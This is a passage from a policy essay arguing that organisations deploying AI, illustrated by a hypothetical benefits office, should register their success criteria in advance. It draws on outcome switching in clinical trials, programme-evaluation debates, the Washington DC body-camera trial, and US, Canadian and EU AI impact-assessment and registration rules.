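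*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which switching outcomes usually made the treatment look better. In one, 19 of the 23 discrepancies that could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result, and in the other 54 of 82 did. The paper also describes a study of 389 trials, in which the third that had changed a registered primary outcome reported larger effects than the rest. But missing data make the direction of a change hard to judge in many cases, and a study of COVID-19 trials found as many unfavourable changes as favourable ones.

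### Entries that are vague or late

That COVID-19 study also shows that a registry entry can be too incomplete to serve as a check. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, Stoll, Lindner and colleagues (2023) examined 87 trials of treatments and preventive measures from the first months of the pandemic. They called a primary outcome complete if the entry specified how and when the researchers would measure it. Only 71 of the 162 registered outcomes (44%) met this modest standard. In 47 of the 87 trials (54%), the entry defined every primary outcome completely.

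If a registered outcome is vague enough, no one can tell whether researchers switched it. Stoll and colleagues could check papers only against outcomes that the registry entry had fully defined. They found discrepancies in 45 of 102 comparisons, and none of the papers justified them. Because the vaguer outcomes were excluded, a registry of vague entries could look better on this measure than one of precise entries.

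Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis in which researchers applied eight definitions of bleeding to the data from a single randomised trial. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none, and the p-value ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.89. If a registry entry had listed the outcome only as "bleeding", the trial's investigators could have reported any of these results and still matched it.

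Many researchers also register too late. In the sample that Dechartres and colleagues studied, investigators had registered 225 of the 322 trials, but only 74 of them on time. They registered 54 after they had finished collecting data for the primary outcome, when they might already have known how the trial had turned out. Many of these trials began before the editors' rule took effect. Of the 133 known to have started in July 2005 or later, investigators registered 69 (52%) on time, and journals published the rest anyway. Researchers also registered 53 of the 87 COVID-19 trials late, and the rush of the pandemic probably contributed.

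### What happens to trials of AI?

Trials of medical AI use the same registries, so they are the closest thing to a test of registration for AI in use. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) covers completed studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that mentioned AI or machine learning. To allow time for publication, it reports separately on those completed before 2021, which included 136 trials. Researchers disclosed results for 41 of these trials (30%) within three years, 15 on the registry and 34 in a journal, with some overlap. For randomised trials, the figure was 27 of 74 (36%).

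The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Maru and colleagues found papers by their registry numbers and by AI-related terms, so they would have missed papers that omitted the number, and they did not count preprints. Some of the trials also used AI only as a research method and were not testing it. Journal publication of the AI studies rose from 9% of those completed in 2018 to 22% of those completed in 2020. Low publication rates are older than medical AI. A 2003 study of a Spanish hospital found that researchers had published 31% of trials within three years.

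Still, most of the medical AI trials that were supposed to report results had none available. If researchers publish successes more readily than failures, the 30% with available results will look better than the full set of trials. Maru and colleagues could not test this without the missing results. Some AI trials do report the outcome they registered, including a large Swedish trial of mammography screening.

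The US law covers few AI studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, regulated only 59 of the 842 completed AI studies in the full sample. Researchers posted results on the registry within three years for 24% of these, compared with 4% of the others. A legal duty may help explain the difference, but regulated studies may also have better staff and more money.

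Published AI trials often fail to report which version of the system they tested. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 randomised trials against a version of the CONSORT guidelines written for AI. Every paper stated the system's intended use, but only 20% met the requirement to state the algorithm version, and only 31% met the requirement on access to the full protocol. A drug normally stays the same during a trial, whereas a provider can update software at any time. If the benefits office registered a target for its assistant and the provider then replaced the model, a reader would need the version history to know which system had met the target.

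### Who checks, and what follows

A registry makes switching detectable, but someone still has to check for it. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to check each trial. When they raised the matter with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its editors replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. That is true, but few readers have hours to spend checking each paper.

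To see how journals respond when someone does check, the team sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all of theirs online, and *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. *JAMA*'s editors suggested that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The editors of *Annals* said that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can turn out to be wrong. That was a fair point, but the team had accepted every change that the researchers declared.

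The researchers themselves had little reason to acknowledge discrepancies, because their papers were already in print and the journals that had accepted them would have had to admit a mistake of their own. Goldacre and colleagues report in the companion paper that only eight of the 58 teams clearly and publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. The 2023 review mentions a trial of checking before publication, in which giving peer reviewers information about a study's registration did not measurably reduce discrepancies.

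Regulators have stronger powers but have often been slow to use them. The Bennett Institute built its website because the FDA does not publicly track who obeys the 2007 law. The FDA does sometimes act. In October 2026 it sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex for failing to report results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In Europe, the campaigner Till Bruckner cites an academic study which found that half of all trials of medicines were breaking a new transparency law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June. The agency announced measures in July and had begun to carry them out by November (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*).

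Companies are more reliable when a regulator has given them a specific task. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that its maker will run further studies. According to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), companies met these obligations for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, and published the vast majority of the results. These studies differ from ordinary trials in many ways, so the comparison is rough. But the FDA knows which studies are due, and the companies still need its goodwill to sell their drugs. A benefits office that registered a target for waiting times would face similar pressure only if someone with a say over its budget or contract went back to the target a year later.

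## What does programme evaluation teach about stated goals?

Most AI deployments are more like public programmes, such as job-training schemes, than like drugs in a trial, because the people involved have different goals and use the system to different degrees. In the benefits office, the managers want shorter waits, the caseworkers want less tedious work and the finance department wants savings. One caseworker may use the assistant on every claim while a colleague ignores it. People who evaluate public programmes have argued for more than fifty years about whether to judge a programme's success by its official goals.

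### From resources to results

Evaluators often begin with a logic model, a diagram of the steps that lead from a programme's resources to its results. Inputs are resources such as money and staff, activities are what people do with them, outputs are the direct products, and outcomes are the changes that follow in people's lives. In the benefits office, the inputs are the licence fee and the caseworkers' time. The activities are drafting, checking and using the summaries. The outputs are finished summaries and decided claims, and the outcome is that claimants get decisions sooner.

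The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends a fuller version, called a theory of change, which also covers risks and the assumptions behind each step. The benefits office assumes that caseworkers spend much of their time reading files, and that they will trust the summaries enough not to read the whole file. If waits don't fall, the office can check which assumption was wrong. This partly answers the objection by Szollosi and colleagues that we learn little from an exact target without a theory behind it.

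A logic model also makes it easier to notice when a deployer promises an outcome and later reports an output. Sidhu and Merluzzi praise Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to shorten the wait for the permits that nurses and contractors need before they can work. The department's output was 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. The estimated $54 million in extra wages from people starting work sooner is closer to an outcome. Neither figure by itself shows how much of the gain came from the AI.

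### Is the goal ready for an evaluation?

In *Program Management and the Federal Evaluator* (1974), Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, asked why evaluations of federal programmes so seldom affected decisions. They put much of the blame on the programmes themselves. Officials had often not defined the result they wanted, or had no plausible explanation of how the programme would produce it. Some lacked the power or desire to act on an evaluator's findings.

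Wholey's remedy was the evaluability assessment, a short study that comes before any evaluation. The assessor reads the programme's documents, interviews managers and staff, draws the logic model and checks it against what people actually do. The assessor then asks whether the goals are well defined, whether the programme could plausibly achieve them, whether anyone can get the data, and whether managers agree on how they will use the results.

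Suppose the benefits office plans to promise to cut its typical 120-day wait by 25%. An assessor finds that claims spend 90 of those days waiting for a doctor's report, which the assistant can't speed up. Even if the assistant halved the other 30 days, the wait would fall by only 15 days, or 12.5%. To reach 25%, the office would have to eliminate all 30. Because it would learn this before paying for a year of the assistant, it could lower the target or spend the money on getting reports faster.

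### When the law requires goals

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires US federal agencies to publish strategic plans, set measurable annual goals and report whether they met them. An agency that misses a goal must explain why and say how it will still meet it or, if the goal was impractical, recommend what to do instead. The law requires the strategic plan in which the SSA named its average speed of answer.

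A 2010 revision added priority goals, which agencies try to reach within about two years, with a named official in charge and a review every quarter. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires the largest agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish an annual list of the main evaluations they plan. It does not require them to deposit an analysis plan for each one.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had a clear goal but did not measure it reliably. In 2011 it shortened its target wait for medical appointments to 14 days, and it judged managers partly on the results. It measured waits from the patient's "desired date", which scheduling staff entered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the figures were unreliable and that staff at one medical centre had changed dates to meet the goal. In 2014 the department's inspector general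 checked the records of 226 veterans in Phoenix and found that they had waited an average of 115 days for a first primary care appointment, compared with the official average of 24.

The department then dropped the 14-day target, which its own audit had found to be unattainable. An evaluability assessment might have shown this in 2011. Registering the target would not have prevented the false figures, because staff falsified them without changing the target. A deployer that registers a success criterion also needs someone with no stake in the result to measure whether it is met.

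Auditors can only report a missed goal if the government stated one. In May 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the Dutch housing minister had overseen the construction of 17,665 flexible homes in four years, against a goal of 15,000 a year. It also found policy areas without reliable, concrete goals, where it could not make this comparison.

### Government teams that post their plans

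Some government teams publish their analysis plans before they analyse the data. The US Office of Evaluation Sciences, which the General Services Administration set up in 2015 to test changes to federal programmes, made this a standard step. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials of "nudges", such as reworded letters, that this office and one other unit had run. The nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. *RCTs to Scale* attributes most of the gap to selective publication. The comparison depended on the units' complete records of trials as well as their analysis plans.

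A trial of police body cameras in Washington, DC, shows what an analysis plan can and can't do for a large deployment. The Lab @ DC, a team of scientists within the city government, ran the trial with the police. According to the team's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*, the city hoped cameras would improve police services, make officers more accountable in individual encounters and strengthen relations with residents.

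*Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017) describes a trial that ran from June 2015 to December 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, making the assignments within each police district so that the groups would be similar. The main outcomes were documented uses of force and civilian complaints, both of which the police already recorded. The researchers also looked at arrests, prosecutions and other outcomes.

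The researchers posted their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, before they saw the outcome data. They also discussed the study at eleven public events. The Lab @ DC's *Stronger Evidence for a Stronger DC* explains that these talks were partly meant to counter people's tendency to judge an evaluation's method by its results. The plan dates from 2017, after the cameras had gone into use, so much of the data was already in police files. One of the three researchers worked in the police chief's office. Outsiders therefore have to trust the team's word that nobody had looked at the data before the team posted the plan.

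The researchers found no statistically significant effect on any outcome. Officers without cameras reported about 807 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year. Cameras added an estimated 74, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 97 fewer to 244 more. They also added an estimated 57 complaints to a base of 280, which was again compatible with no effect.

The researchers called these effects very small, but the intervals include changes that many residents would care about. A threshold would have helped in interpreting the result. If the city had promised a 20% fall in uses of force, the trial would have shown fairly clearly that the cameras did not achieve it, but the result would have been inconclusive for a promised fall of 10%.

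The team considered several explanations for finding no effect, including the reforms that the department had already made under federal oversight. Officers with and without cameras also worked side by side, so the cameras may have changed the behaviour of officers who weren't wearing one. The researchers checked uses of force at night, when fewer bystanders are filming, and again found no effect. They disclosed that this check was not in their plan.

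### What became of the cameras

The city kept the cameras. It had begun giving them to the comparison group in December 2016, ten months before it published the results. The analysis plan therefore constrained the researchers, but the city had largely made its decision already.

Peter Newsham, the police chief, admitted he was surprised by the result and suggested that officers might have been "doing the right thing in the first place" (KCUR's *Body Cam Study Shows No Effect On Police Use Of Force* (2017)). Harlan Yu of Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights, asked what the cameras were for if they didn't change behaviour. Newsham answered that they gave the department legitimacy, because it could back up its account of an incident. For instance, after officers fatally shot a man on Christmas Day, some people suggested he had been unarmed, but Newsham said the footage showed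 the man with a knife. In the city's announcement, Newsham went further and said the study "only reassures us" of the cameras' value (Executive Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Bowser Releases Body-Worn Camera Study Findings* (2017)).

This last remark is hard to defend, since the study had found no benefit on anything it measured. But it isn't clear that the city redefined its goals, because accountability had been one of its hopes from the start. The trial did not test whether residents trusted the police more, and The Lab @ DC left that question for later work. The city had not ranked its goals. If it had, residents could have known whether a null result on force and complaints was a serious failure or a disappointment on a secondary aim.

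The cameras are still in use. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that grades programmes on their evidence, rates the camera programme "Ineffective", meaning it is unlikely to produce its intended outcomes. The Metropolitan Police Department's *Body-Worn Camera Program Report* (2024) nevertheless credits the cameras with much the same benefits the city hoped for at launch. A 2015 law specifies which figures the report must contain. For the second half of 2023, they include 234,687 hours of recordings, 158 camera failures and 10,674 videos used in internal investigations. Nearly all of these figures measure activities or outputs, which show that the police use the footage but not whether residents trust the police more.

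Since the trial, the DC police's body cameras have gained another public use. A 2026 city law requires the police to release their footage when federal agents open fire. The first footage released under the law, reported in WTOP's *DC police release bodycam video in Oct. 2025 shooting* (2026), recorded the sound of the shots and what followed, but did not show the agent shooting. An evaluator who looked only at the trial's outcomes would have had no reason to count this use.

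### The case against judging by goals

The philosopher and evaluator Michael Scriven thought that evaluators should sometimes avoid learning a programme's official goals. In *Pros and Cons about Goal-Free Evaluation* (1972), he argued that people who know what a programme is meant to do look for that and treat everything else as a side effect. But a side effect can matter more than the goal. A goal-free evaluator finds out what the programme actually did and compares it with what the people affected needed. An evaluator who knew that the benefits assistant was meant to shorten waits might time the decisions and never notice that the summaries left out details that helped claimants.

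Scriven's argument is good advice on where to look, but a weaker reason not to state goals. A goal-free evaluator still has to decide which needs count, and does so after seeing the effects. Someone who examines dozens of possible effects will also find some by chance, as with the ten measures in the earlier example. Claimants also can't learn from a goal-free evaluation whether the office kept its promise. Scriven also pointed out that an evaluator can start without the goals and learn them later, but can't unlearn them. A deployer could therefore deposit its statement before launch and keep it from one evaluator until that person has reported.

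The sociologist Carol Weiss studied how governments use evaluations. In *Where Politics and Evaluation Research Meet* (1973), she explained that a programme's supporters have to win over people with different values and interests before it can start. They therefore make grand and sometimes incompatible promises, which become the programme's official goals. Vague wording can help keep these groups' support. If the benefits office had to rank shorter waits above savings and staff comfort, it might lose the backing of the finance department or the union.

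Supporters of police body cameras wanted them for different reasons. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock note in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* that groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Black Lives Matter urged the police to adopt them, either to improve policing or at least to document it. Police departments had their own reasons. The trial found no change in behaviour, but anyone who had mainly wanted documentation could reasonably keep supporting the cameras.

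Weiss's argument shows that a precise goal makes political support harder to keep, and that the stated goal may not be what most supporters wanted. But a vague goal also does harm, often to people outside the coalition. Claimants can't hold an office to a goal that it kept vague so that everyone could agree. A deployer can reduce both problems by recording each party's goal and naming one that will decide whether the deployment succeeded. If the parties can't agree on that one, the people paying for the system should know before they sign the contract.

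Michael Quinn Patton objected to the assumption that a programme should settle into a fixed form before anyone judges it. In *Developmental Evaluation* (2011), he described evaluators who join a team while it is still inventing something, give it data as the work goes on and help it adapt. The team may learn that it misunderstood the problem, so holding it to its first plan would punish it for learning. Many AI projects are like this. An office that uses AI to help caseworkers read claims faster might discover in the first month that faster reading makes little difference and that claimants mainly need help filling in the form.

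The British government now encourages a similar approach, "Test and Learn", in which teams try out a policy on a small scale and adjust it before a full evaluation. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes the government's new evaluation guidance as a move from measuring what happened towards improving programmes in real time. The same update recommends preregistering evaluation protocols. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the benefits office can rewrite its assistant every week and still be judged on waiting times. The office needs an amendment only if it changes the problem it is trying to solve. In that case, Patton's argument supports making the change openly, because the reason for it is part of what the team has learned.

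Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system exists to do what it constantly fails to do. On this view, the deposited statement is irrelevant, and the benefits assistant is a tool for making caseworkers happier. The maxim is useful against an organisation that cites its good intentions year after year while nothing improves. But if a system's purpose is whatever it does, no system can fail at its purpose, and the managers of the benefits office could use the maxim to excuse any result. In a 2025 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point with the example of a cancer hospital, whose purpose would have to be curing only two-thirds of its patients. Beer's comparison between stated purpose and behaviour also works better when the stated purpose is on record.

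### Fix the goal and look for everything else

These objections are mostly about what evaluators look at, while preregistration concerns what a deployer may later claim. A deployer can therefore accept much of what Scriven and Patton say and still register a goal. The deployer names the outcome that will decide whether the deployment met its purpose, and also plans to look for unexpected effects. Those effects can influence whether the deployer keeps the system, but they can't change whether the deployment met its registered goal.

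In the benefits office, the managers would report that waits had not fallen, so the assistant had missed its goal. They would add that caseworkers liked it, and could argue for renewing the contract on that ground. Whoever controls the budget might agree, but would know they were paying for staff comfort.

In *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, their guidance for the British government, Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink make the same distinction. They ask evaluators to separate confirmatory questions, which have a hypothesis and an outcome fixed before anyone examines the data, from exploratory ones. Findings on exploratory questions are provisional and will often need further research before anyone acts on them. That rule is sensible for unexpected benefits but too slow for serious harms. If the office finds that the summaries are leading to wrongful refusals, it should act without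 waiting for a second study.

The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests ways to find such effects. In a "pre-mortem", participants imagine before launch that the system has failed and propose reasons why. In "outcome harvesting", evaluators collect evidence of any change during the deployment and then work backwards to see whether the system contributed to it. Both work better with good records from before launch, but according to the guidance, AI can make this baseline hard to define, for example when a system does something nobody did before.

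### What British guidance now requires

The AI guidance supplements the *Magenta Book*, the government's main handbook on evaluation. The government published the guidance in December 2024, revised it in July 2025 and still listed it in December 2026, beside the new material on Test and Learn. The guidance tells evaluators to plan before launch, describe exactly what they compare the system with, and specify which AI model the office used. Because the system may keep changing, the guidance recommends quick studies during early testing and a full evaluation after roll-out, which evaluators may need to repeat. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026) names learning and accountability as the two main reasons to evaluate, and says they can be difficult to balance.

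Blumenau and colleagues recommend that all government evaluators finish their plans, time-stamp them and archive them within the department before collecting or analysing data. They expect publication only where it is proportionate, because programmes change, the work isn't justified for small projects, and some plans contain sensitive information. A department that doesn't want to publish can email a copy to the Evaluation Task Force, the central unit that oversees government evaluation, so that there is a record of the plan outside the department.

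Programme evaluations also show that a plan can be firm about the goal and flexible about the method. The evaluators of the Office for Value for Money, a Treasury team that looked for waste, published their measures of success in advance but did not commit to a precise method. In a trial of employment support for people with health conditions, the evaluators published a full protocol before the service began and described later changes in amendments. Blumenau and colleagues ask evaluators who depart from a statistical plan to also report the results of an analysis close to the original, even if the headline result comes from a different one.

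The government's Evaluation Registry requires much less. Under the Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry*, central departments have had to register every planned, live and completed evaluation since April 2024, no later than the first round of data collection. If a department repeatedly fails to do so, the Task Force can report it to the statistics regulator and the Treasury's spending teams. The registry opened in March 2025 and contains more than 2,000 evaluations (Evaluation Task Force, 2026).

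A registry entry needs only a title, the type of evaluation, a short description of the programme and an expected publication date, which the department can change at any time. The registry can therefore show whether a department has withheld an evaluation, but not whether it has changed its success criterion. It also covers evaluations rather than deployments, so a department that doesn't plan to evaluate an AI system has nothing to register. Evaluation is compulsory only for the government's major projects and where the Treasury or legislation requires it. Most agencies and other public bodies are exempt from the registry rule, and a benefits office run by a local council would not have to register anything.

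## What do impact assessments and AI registers make deployers state?

A public body with no evaluation to register may still have to document the AI systems it uses. Some authorities complete an algorithmic impact assessment before launching a system, a structured document on its purpose, expected benefits and possible harms. Others list the systems they use in a public AI register, also called an inventory. If these forms already made the benefits office name its success criterion and leave it on record, there would be little need for anything new.

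### Where the forms came from

AI impact assessments are modelled on those in environmental law. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to describe the likely environmental effects of a major project, such as a motorway, before going ahead with it. For decades they also had to state the project's "purpose and need", mainly because this determined which alternatives they had to compare. If the purpose was to relieve traffic between two towns, a railway might count as an alternative. Stating the purpose did not commit the agency to checking whether traffic had eased after the road opened.

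Privacy law borrowed the method of impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems that hold personal information before introducing them. European data protection law has required a similar assessment for risky uses of data since 2018.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, adapted the idea to algorithms. Its report, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, proposed that public agencies assess their automated decision systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias. Agencies would also give outside researchers access, tell the public about a system before buying it, and invite comments. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Sonia Katyal, recommends similar impact statements for companies, along with codes of conduct and whistleblower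 protection, to expose threats to civil rights that the state was not addressing.

*Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 study from the research institute Data & Society, compared algorithmic impact assessments with older kinds of impact assessment. Moss, Watkins and colleagues warned that assessors partly construct the "impacts" they report, because they choose what to measure, and people can suffer harms that no measure captures. The same is true of benefits, but the study was mainly concerned with systems that hurt people, including systems that did exactly what their owners wanted. Most of the resulting forms include the system's purpose because assessors need to know it before they can work out what might go wrong.

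### The American assessment

The main US instrument is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. The memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to government services. Intelligence agencies do not have to complete the assessment, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

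If the benefits office were a federal agency, it could dispute whether its assistant is high-impact. A system can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision. But if caseworkers read the whole file and use the summary only as a guide, the summary may not be a principal basis for any decision, in which case the office would not need an assessment.

An agency that does need one has to cover seven topics:

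- the intended purpose and expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the model
- the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- the schedule for reassessment
- the costs and any expected savings
- the findings of a reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The first topic comes close to a preregistration. The agency must support its purpose and expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compare the expected effects with its existing processes. This comparison is useful because an office that recorded its current waiting times for the assessment would have a baseline to measure against a year later.

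The word "or" weakens the rest, because the office could comply with a paragraph explaining why summaries ought to help claimants, without giving any figures. It could also choose from a wide range of benefits, since the memorandum mentions costs, customer experience and other positive outcomes without ranking them. Vought defines customer experience as the public's perceptions and satisfaction, so the office could not use its staff survey under that label, but it could list happier caseworkers as a positive outcome.

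The memorandum does not require an agency to state how large a benefit would justify keeping a system. It requires an official to sign for the risk, but not for the expected benefit. An agency must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an "appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is and need not record it in advance. It must also monitor for adverse effects on the system's performance and security. According to the text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), the agency's chief AI officer must set up processes to measure the "performance and effectiveness" of high-impact systems, but need not compare the results with the benefit the agency predicted.

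Outsiders may never see the assessment, because agencies must document it and be ready to report to OMB but must publish only exceptions to the rules and the annual inventory of AI uses. The 2024 inventory had entries for each system's intended purpose and expected benefits, so some of this information becomes public in a shorter form. According to a footnote, the memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant could not use it to make the office produce a better statement.

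### Pilots and waivers

Vought gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems followed the required practices, and told them to stop using any that did not. Pilots are exempt if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum sets no maximum for either. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. Where possible, people who may interact with the system must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also follow the required practices where practicable.

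Exempting a small trial from a long form is reasonable, but the first results come in while the exemption applies. Suppose the benefits office gives the assistant to twenty caseworkers for three months. Waits do not change, but the caseworkers like the tool. The office then decides to deploy it to everyone and completes its impact assessment, where it lists better support for caseworkers as the expected benefit. The assessment is on time and the expectation is sincere, but the office chose the criterion after seeing the results, so it has not preregistered anything by the standard that Lakens and his co-authors set.

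Three months of data from the same pilot could help the office find a measure it can collect reliably and set a realistic target for the full launch. The office would then need to judge the launch on new results and record separately what it had hoped to get from the pilot. The memorandum permits this but does not require it.

An agency can also waive individual requirements if its chief AI officer finds in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law permits, publish a summary with the reasons. The agency does not have to publish its certificates for pilots, so the public may find out that it has skipped a requirement for a system in full use, but not that it has tried out a system without any assessment.

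### The Canadian questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and has amended it several times. The directive covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or assist the people who make them, so it would probably cover the benefits assistant. Before such a system goes into production, the department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions.

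The questionnaire produces two scores. One measures the risks, such as effects on people's rights, health or income and how easily the department could reverse them. The other measures the precautions, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. The result, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. A system with a risk score of 56% would be in Level III, but with enough precautions it would fall to Level II. The level determines which safeguards are required; in Levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision.

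Several questions concern purpose. The department selects one or more reasons for automating from a list that includes clearing a backlog, improving the quality of decisions and cutting costs. It describes the needs of the people it serves and how the system will meet them, and says whether it considered non-automated alternatives. It also describes the improvements it expects, and the instructions suggest that this answer could include programme indicators and performance targets.

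The benefits office could therefore write either a complete success criterion or just "faster and more consistent service" in the box on expected improvements and get the same score, because the tool does not score free text. The score determines how much further work a department has to do, so staff have good reason to answer the risk questions carefully and less reason to spend time describing the promised benefit.

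The directive is stronger on later reporting. Departments must publish the final results of the assessment and update it when the system's functionality or scope changes. They must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system has been in meeting the programme's objectives, which is a rare duty to report publicly on benefit. However, the directive sets no date or format for this report and doesn't require departments to use the measures they mentioned before launch.

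### What the EU means by purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider sets a system's "intended purpose", which describes a use rather than a result. The definition, reproduced in the Act's *Annex IX*, covers "the specific context and conditions of use", so the assistant's intended purpose might be "summarising benefit claims for trained caseworkers", with no mention of waiting times.

One might expect a deployer to add its own purpose in the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to complete this assessment before they deploy most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose" and states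 how long and how often it will use it. It also identifies the groups affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. It must then notify the national authority of the results.

No part of this assessment concerns benefit. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether this kind of assessment adequately protects human rights, and argues that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. Adequate protection is the right thing to examine in a rights assessment, but even an improved version would let the benefits office deploy its assistant without stating that the assistant was meant to shorten waits.

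The omission is a little surprising, because the benefit often matters in human rights law. A government that interferes with someone's privacy normally has to show that the interference serves a legitimate aim and is likely to achieve it. The data protection assessment similarly requires the organisation to judge whether its use of data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The 2026 amendments to the Act let a deployer reuse relevant parts of that assessment in its rights assessment. But the purpose it states is often as general as "processing benefit claims", so reusing it would not necessarily give an auditor anything to test.

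Registration adds little more information. A public authority that deploys a high-risk system must register its use in an EU database. The EU AI Act's *Annex 8* lists what the entry must contain, including contact details, a link to the provider's own entry, and summaries of the rights assessment and the data protection assessment. The list does not include the authority's reason for buying the system, and the link leads to the provider's description of its product.

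### The new European timetable

As of December 2026, most of these European duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rights assessment, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as partly applicable, with full effect in 2028.

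It is less clear whether the duty to register in the database has started. The postponement covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in the fifth, so on paper the duty still began in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, does not list registration among the dates that changed. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The rights assessment that a deployer has to summarise in its entry has been postponed too, so a public body that registered now would be asked to summarise an assessment it does not yet have to carry out.

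Providers and deployers of systems already in use have even more time to comply. The new rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that launched its assistant in December 2026 might therefore have no European assessment to complete for more than three years, and by then it would already know how the deployment had turned out.

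The amendments also shortened the registration form for providers who argue that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk. A provider can argue this if, for instance, the system only does preparatory work, which could plausibly describe summarising claims. The provider must still register the system and its intended purpose, but no longer has to summarise its reasons on the form. It must keep its full reasoning on file for authorities that ask.

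### A trial registry that few people can read

Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which covers testing in real-world conditions, is the closest legal equivalent to clinical trial registration. It lets a provider, alone or with a future deployer, test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. The provider must first submit a plan to the national authority that sets out the test's objectives, methodology, scope and monitoring. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test is considered approved unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

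The provider must also register the test. As in medicine, each test gets a unique number, and an outside body holds the plan before the test begins. But the entry contains much less than an entry in a trial registry. Apart from the number and the names of those involved, Annex IX requires only a brief description of the system and its intended purpose, a summary of the plan's main characteristics, and a note if the test stops. A provider could complete the entry without naming a main outcome.

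The EU AI Act's *Article 71* opens most of the EU database to everyone, but only national authorities and the Commission can read the records of real-world tests, unless the provider agrees to publish them. When a test ends, the provider has to notify the authority of the final outcomes but has no duty to tell anyone else. Goldacre and colleagues could find switched outcomes in medicine because the registry was public, whereas usually only officials could check European AI tests in the same way.

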